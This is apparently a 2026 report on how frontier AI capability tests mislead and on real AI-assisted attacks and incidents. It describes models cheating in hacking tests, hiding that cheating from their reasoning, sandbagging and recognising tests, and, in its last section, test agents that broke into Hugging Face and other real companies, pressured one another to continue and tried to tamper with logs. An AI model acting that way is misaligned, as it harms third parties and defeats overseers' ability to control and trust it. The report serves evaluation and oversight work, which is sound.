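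The token cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra computing. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest of these tasks takes an expert only about 12 hours.

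Larger inference compute budgets do not improve scores on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared six models' average scores at the limits published tests typically use with their average scores at much higher limits.

| Test | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
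| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the tests' typical limits were already generous. HealthBench scores barely changed even with 625 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. If so, tight limits are a bigger problem for tests of hacking than for tests of written advice.

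AISI's remedy is to report the score at each token budget and to keep raising the budget until doing so no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. This works only if scores level off at a budget the tester can test. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are minimums.

### How many attempts count

A model that fails on nearly every attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once if it gets enough attempts, so one tester could correctly report that it nearly always fails and another that it can do the task. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at some attack, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of at least one success is about 40% in ten attempts and about 92% (1 − 0.95^50) in 50. At $10 an attempt, 50 attempts would cost $500.

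The same effect appears in real results from Irregular's simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, 1.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved six. But Astra's average success rate was more than twice Sol's.

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. A model might average 5% over 20 tasks because it always solves one of them and never solves the rest. Fifty attempts at any of the other 19 would then all fail. Testers can detect this only if they run each task several times and look at the results for each task separately.

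Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tolerate failures and recognise a success. A working exploit is easy to recognise, but a flawed laboratory plan may look as good as a sound one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could keep submitting answers gained 25.2 points when told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without this feedback. Even the smaller gain is overstated, because the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

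Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. The model in the example would cost $200 per success. This figure usually falls as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can compare it with what a criminal group could pay. However, it leaves out the consequences of being caught, which may matter more than the computing cost in an attack on a monitored network.

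### Scores that are too high

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the answers, or something close to them, during training. A clear case occurred on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI gave Astra the description of one flaw and the code that fixed it, but Astra failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the engine, which earns full marks under the test's rules.

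Astra's exploit is evidence of some skill, but the task was meant to test what Astra could do with the flaw it was given. OpenAI accepts that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score. Memorization cannot explain all of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra was also far ahead on V8 flaws published after its training data ends. Testing on new flaws only helps temporarily, since they will be in the training data of later models. ExploitGym instead counts a success only if a second model confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw.

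Contamination can make a test overstate a model's ability to discover software flaws, but a model that has memorized last year's flaws is still a danger to a hospital that has not installed last year's updates, whether or not the model could have discovered those flaws itself.

Faulty grading can distort a score even when the model behaves normally. In SEC-bench Pro, models must find 183 known flaws in two browser engines and produce an input that triggers each one. The benchmark's public grading program ran the input on a flawed version of the engine, a repaired version and the latest version. OpenAI found that this did not reliably identify which flaw the input had triggered. A model could therefore get credit for triggering the wrong flaw or lose credit for finding the right one, and OpenAI did not say which error was more common. OpenAI added a second AI agent to review the model's work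 and check whether repairing the relevant code stopped the input from working. That agent can also make mistakes, and scores from the new grader are not comparable with those from the old one.

Cheating is harder to deal with because the model itself produces the misleading result. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in its hacking tests without being prompted. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target (including the ones they were running on), and probed the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%.

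More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter more than raw ability. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. It planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that models were not supposed to attack, and chose very hard or impossible tasks to make cheating more likely. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attempted to attack the off-limits part in 55.4% of runs. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did, and it solved the real task 1.3% of the time.

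AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated a published result, though it cannot rule out undetected cheating. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because models described their cheating attempts as wrong less than half the time and often called them permitted. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. Automated monitors can cover far more transcripts than people, but AISI's may have missed some cases, so the cheating rates it reports are minimums. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built a similar tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

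Testers who find cheating have to decide how to score it. If they count it as failure, they may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. If they discard the run, they lose evidence. When METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may reduce the problem, but they cannot help with a model that understands a rule and breaks it anyway. AISI saw models consider in writing whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

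### Tests that no longer inform

OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to judge whether a model had High hacking ability, because they had become saturated, meaning that strong models all scored near the top. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but not that it falls short of a higher level.

The highest possible score on a test may also be below 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a rise from 94% to 95% may not reflect any real improvement. OpenAI thinks scores on HealthBench are close to such a limit.

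Anthropic tested whether models can run influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared to be saturated and relied on simulation, so the high score does not establish how well the model could manipulate real people.

An accidental hint can make a test misleading well before models master the subject. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some unfinished versions of its models inferred it from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". If credit required exactly the right selection, a model choosing at random among all 31 possible selections would be right about 3% of the time. A model using the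 hint could pick one protein at random and be right 20% of the time without any knowledge of biology, and the warning threshold was only 30%. Astra scored 0%, so it does not seem to have benefited from the hint. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, which reveal such a problem only if they mention the hint.

When models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one. Some tests last longer because no model can reach the maximum. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time saved, so a perfect score would require training a model in no time. MLE-Bench Revised ranks a model's solutions against a set of strong ones and keeps the most informative of the older problems. But a new test has no track record, and OpenAI calls the thresholds for its newest biology tests preliminary. Companies therefore tend to lose their basis for comparison when models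 are improving fastest.

### Models that recognise a test

All these remedies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 raised the possibility much more often than earlier models. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, so the model may register the difference even when it does not mention it.

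More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, but it may still do so. OpenAI had Astra continue more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' real work, with another model simulating the responses of the software tools. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it.

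A model that recognises a test may fail a task on purpose, or follow the rules because it expects someone to check. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a skill, and its compliance is weaker evidence that it behaves well. A genuine success still counts, because recognising a test does not give a model skills that it lacks.

It is uncertain how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion cannot remove awareness that a model doesn't mention. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because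 the rate of awareness was high and it had only three days of testing.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, threatens the whole method because companies argue that a model is below a threshold when it fails their tests. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without detection if testers told it to. The company says that such findings come largely from adversarial instructions, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions in its alignment tests.

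The reply is fair in that being able to hide a skill is different from being inclined to hide it. But the evidence about Astra's inclinations also comes from tests, many of which it may have recognised. This doubt applies to the areas where OpenAI concluded that Astra fell short, including AI research and the design of new biological weapons, but not to its Critical rating for hacking, which is based on what it succeeded in doing.

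In 2025, AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Companies can also look for evidence of it outside formal tests. If a model fixes difficult bugs for its developer's staff every day but fails similar problems in a test, the test score is suspect. This check is much easier for programming than for weapons design, which no company asks its models to do as everyday work.

### What a sound report discloses

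Readers can check for many of these errors if a report describes the test in enough detail. They need to know the budget in tokens, steps, time and money, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. For a success rate, they need the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. They also need to know which tools the model had, whether it could use the internet, and whether it could find out that an answer was wrong and try again.

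A capability test can also mislead if it used a different version of the model from the one released. SecureBio's scores for Astra came from pre-release versions, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A test report should count refusals separately and give scores before and after any adjustment for them. If it compares the model with people, it should also state how many took part, their expertise, how long they worked and what they could consult.

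The uncertainty of a test result depends as much on the number of different tasks as on the number of runs. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even while their overall scores rose, so a test with only a few tasks could show a decline that a larger one would not. Testers should also report cheating, signs of evaluation awareness, how many transcripts a person read, and any corrections. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly, and noted the change at the top of the document.

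Some details of a capability test have to stay private. If a company published the tasks, anyone could check the grading, but later models could learn the answers, and biology or hacking tasks might help an attacker. The company can instead show the tasks and transcripts to outside evaluators who are free to publish their conclusions.

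## Attacks by people using AI

A successful break-in at a company shows that the attack was possible, but it is much harder to work out what AI contributed. The AI developer has a record of what the attacker asked its model to do, the victim has a record of what happened on its network, and investigators seldom have both.

### Who sees what

AI developers have the most direct evidence of these attacks. Their automated systems flag suspicious requests, and staff then read the account's conversations, which may contain target lists, attack code and stolen data. OpenAI began publishing reports on such accounts in February 2024. By the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had acted against more than 40 networks, whose activities included hacking, scams and state surveillance.

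A developer can see only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Some also make their requests appear to come from other customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who did this by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. A developer may also need outside help to notice abuse. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

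Security firms and national agencies usually start with evidence from the victim. They infer the use of AI from signs such as a tool known to run on a language model, code that looks machine-written, or activity too fast for a person. These signs can suggest AI where there was none, since ordinary scanning programs are also fast. They can also be missing when AI was used, since an attacker who had a chatbot write a convincing email may leave no trace of it. Victims therefore rarely know whether AI was involved. Many must notify a regulator of a breach, but those notifications are more useful for counting breaches than for finding out how they happened.

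Published cases also tend to be the striking ones. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Outsiders cannot inspect the account logs behind these cases. Such a collection can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how often.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of everyday misuse because it covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each user did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

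Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk user. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks test a similar ability, so few of these attackers were using models in the way that the most worrying tests measure.

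This may be changing. Anthropic gave each user a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the share among all malicious users may differ. The score combines who the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage, so a user who built working malware could score high without attacking anyone.

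The number of techniques a user tried was a weak indicator of how dangerous that user was. The median user tried 16, and the user with the maximum score tried 30, about the same as dozens of medium-risk users. That user stood out because of how many stages of an attack the AI linked together by itself.

### How much of the work the AI did

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were having AI models carry out attacks instead of just asking them for advice. One criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data and demand payment for it. The attacks hit 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and emergency services, and some demands were above $500,000, according to BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025). Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*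 (2025) reports that Claude chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms.

The November report concerned the user with the maximum risk score, which Anthropic believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its members told Claude they worked for a security firm carrying out authorised tests. They then had Claude look for weaknesses, break in, move through networks and collect data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented attack of its kind and states that people reportedly stepped in only for strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving data theft.

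The Congressional Research Service adds that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Anthropic itself had said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check its results. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because if a model runs thousands of commands and a person makes six decisions, the model has taken nearly all of the actions, but the six decisions may have determined whether the attack succeeded. The campaign is good evidence that a model could carry out long stretches of a real intrusion, but it does little to show that the model could have run the operation alone.

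By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that many kinds of attacker had adopted this way of working. Its report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and four of the hacking cases in it show the range of attackers.

| Attackers | What they used AI for | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group, probably the one known as Midnight Blizzard | Sending deceptive emails, sorting stolen data, and rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it | Targeted more than 20 organisations; took over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
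| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion | Finding leaked passwords and keys, exploring networks and copying data | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security products for unknown flaws, then writing and testing exploits | Targeted about 50 organisations; found several previously unknown flaws |
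| One French-speaking political activist | Finding exposed keys, building an exploit and making stolen personal data searchable | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

The activist's case is the clearest sign that AI can replace a team. One person broke into a third of the targets, which included political parties and media organisations, and built a search engine to look up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but there is no control group to show what would have happened without AI.

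People still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed what they had stolen. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to its severity.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is similar. In June 2026, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against Asian technology firms. One agent mapped the target and switched between tools on its own. In August, US agencies warned of attackers using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers that run industrial equipment. PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'* quotes the agencies as saying that the attackers were scouting installations and developing their capabilities, but not that they had damaged anything.

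The attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. The cases also ended before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They therefore show what people did with models less capable than the frontier ones, and they are not evidence for or against the test results that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attributed the rise to attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses more quickly. They were using free programs such as ARTEX, built for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to try to break into its systems. These programs give a language model the tools and instructions to look for and exploit weaknesses.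 Attackers often ran them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that some of the attacks knocked services offline and others breached systems. The attackers relied on default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. They did not need known flaws that organisations had failed to fix, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. AI tools could now find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

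The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. In some incidents, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to having privileged access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). One break-in at a supplier led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts, though these may not have succeeded.

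By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The security firm Infrawatch found several such programs on a total of 8,105 machines. These figures count installations. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and an attacker can use one installation against many organisations, so the number of attacks could be much lower or much higher.

*Double Trouble*, a November 2026 article by Nippon.com, says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from under seven to about 52. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many. A break-in at one supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. Even so, an increase this large is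 unlikely to be ordinary variation, and it coincided with the rise in the UK.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. AI tools carried out several stages of the intrusions with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to enter US government systems, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the link to China, and China denies it.

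A feared wave of attacks on websites had not appeared by late October. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The flaws could in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. News of them leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

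By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder might wait before using or selling access. Still, the case suggests that a dangerous flaw in very common software need not cause immediate widespread damage if its maintainers and users react quickly.

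### Putting the numbers in proportion

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

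The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, but the number exploited doubled because the total number of flaws doubled. In round numbers, it rose from 700 of 50,000 flaws to 1,400 of 100,000 in 2026. The true number for 2026 may be higher, because attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws and some attacks go undetected.

These figures count flaws, not victims, and attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The figures also leave out most of the autumn attacks that the NCSC described, because a default password isn't a newly recorded software flaw. The share of flaws that are exploited could therefore stay at 1.4% even if break-ins increased greatly.

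The UK's totals provide a baseline from before the autumn. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported in April that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, which would be about 208 a year. The two figures probably use different categories, so anyone comparing the coming year with this one will first have to check that the definitions match.

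### New attacks, or old ones made cheaper

Most official assessments favour the view that AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a much greater scale but had not created new ways of attacking, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. A year earlier, OpenAI had similarly seen no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Amazon's account of a campaign across more than 55 countries also fits this view. The security vendor Penligent notes that the attackers exploited no flaw in the firewalls they targeted. They got in through exposed login pages with weak passwords, and AI helped them do it on a large scale.

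The other view is that some attackers have already gained abilities they would not otherwise have had. The group that included Chinese undergraduates used models to search for flaws in network and security products around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though the group had not necessarily confirmed them all. The French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw on at least four websites. Google also reported on an exploit developed with AI in 2026.

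Anthropic nonetheless concluded that no operation in its report relied on an entirely novel technique. An attacker can use a known technique to exploit a newly discovered flaw. Defenders who know the technique can prepare for it, but they cannot fix the flaw until they learn about it.

A model can reach a threshold without using a new technique. The Chinese-speaking group's work looks much like the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that OpenAI's High level covers. None of the public cases clearly reaches Critical, which requires a model to attack hardened targets by itself. People had built the workflows and picked the products to search, and the systems attacked in the autumn were poorly protected.

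Cheaper attacks can add up to severe harm. Suppose that breaking into a small company takes $5,000 of skilled labour, succeeds 2% of the time and earns $50,000 when it succeeds. The average return is $1,000, so a criminal would lose an average of $4,000 per attempt and have no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the average attempt makes a profit of $800, and a criminal who tries it on 1,000 companies can expect to break into 20 of them. Many organisations become worth attacking for the first time, even though the method and success rate haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic makes the same point about the costs and payoffs it observed.

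The evidence so far supports the first view for most attacks and the second for a few, but the balance may shift. The NCSC had forecast that AI's most significant effect on hacking up to 2027 would very probably come from finding flaws and building exploits. The autumn attackers found plenty of victims without doing either, so they had little reason to use harder methods. Attackers will have more reason to use them if organisations fix their weak passwords and exposed systems.

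### Propaganda and fraud

The persuasion trials found that models can shift people's views in a conversation. In real propaganda campaigns, the harder problem has been reaching an audience. Anthropic described nine operations. One, which it traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response. The operations that reached the most people did so through state media, including radio and television stations that already had an audience.

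Much of the work in such campaigns is clerical. In one operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. They also had ChatGPT polish reports on their work and write code to log in to their accounts automatically. This kind of help makes a campaign easier to run, but it has little to do with the systematic changes in belief that Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold describes.

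Fraudsters have less trouble getting attention, because their victims are looking for someone to talk to. Anthropic found a Chinese company running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of human users. In two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. When users grew suspicious, the company paid real people to appear on video calls. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, so the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

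The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, according to WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.8 billion reported for all internet crime. The true share is probably higher, since victims can report AI only if they recognise it. However, the figure does not show how much criminals would have stolen without AI.

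### The record on biological misuse

No publicly confirmed biological attack has involved material help from AI. The most detailed evidence of possible misuse is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five research projects and no attacks. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of this kind. It does not claim the scientists involved meant any harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot investigate the cases.

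In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the applicants as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They were using a platform that hid its users' location from Anthropic and rerouted requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and developed the rerouting further.

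The second researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on newer models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons.

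These cases show that trained scientists want this help and will evade restrictions to get it. They provide little evidence about the threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with only basic training. They are also hard to interpret because nearly all such research has a legitimate use. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government could hide a weapons project among them, and the researchers might not know its purpose.

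The absence of a known attack is only weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the risk, because such attacks would be rare even if AI had made them much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with sufficiently capable AI. The chance of seeing no such epidemic over two years is 99.4% at the lower rate and 97.0% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 49.4% chance of being right after two years without such an epidemic. It would take about 57 years without one to halve the odds in favour of the higher rate.

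Smaller attacks and failed attempts should be more common than catastrophic epidemics, so their absence would be somewhat more informative if investigators could be confident of detecting them. But a failed attempt may go unnoticed, and a project begun with help from a 2026 model might take years to produce anything. Records of attempts, such as those Anthropic published, can therefore give earlier warning than a count of attacks.

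## Incidents in which models went beyond their authorised limits

In the attacks described so far, people deliberately used AI to help them do harm. In 2026 several developers and AISI also disclosed cases in which models broke into real systems or misused real websites without anyone asking them to. Most of the models were taking a hacking test at the time. The disclosures began in July, after Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems.

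### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the agents' full ability. It had also tried to cut the test machines off from the internet.

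OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and some used flaws in the service to get online. An internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the package service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff closed off that access and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not yet understand that the agents had been working together.

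The agents were online again the next day. From 10 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, using login details that people had accidentally left public and flaws in the systems themselves. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

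Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

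OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' persistence partly to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. Many therefore kept attacking for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

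Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because the instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, and another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared notes. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI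 asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the investigation does little to explain why OpenAI failed to act on them.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents on 24 July. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed.

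All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it affected | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
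| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran malicious software it had published, and a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | Systems belonging to third parties | Attacked after trying to abandon the task and finding that it could not |

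By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without the review these cases might have remained unknown.

Google's case dates from May. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Irregular had again given a fictional target the name of a real business and left internet access open by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's network and used publicly available credentials to enter two others. Irregular alerted Google in late July, but Google did not disclose the incident until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September.

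Google argued that it did not need to disclose the case because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google also compared the test to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has agreed to let people look. Gemini had already broken in by the time it stopped, although stopping does count in its favour.

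Meta disclosed a similar case in August. According to IBM, a misconfiguration gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test by Irregular, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular said that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment or carried out a sophisticated attack.

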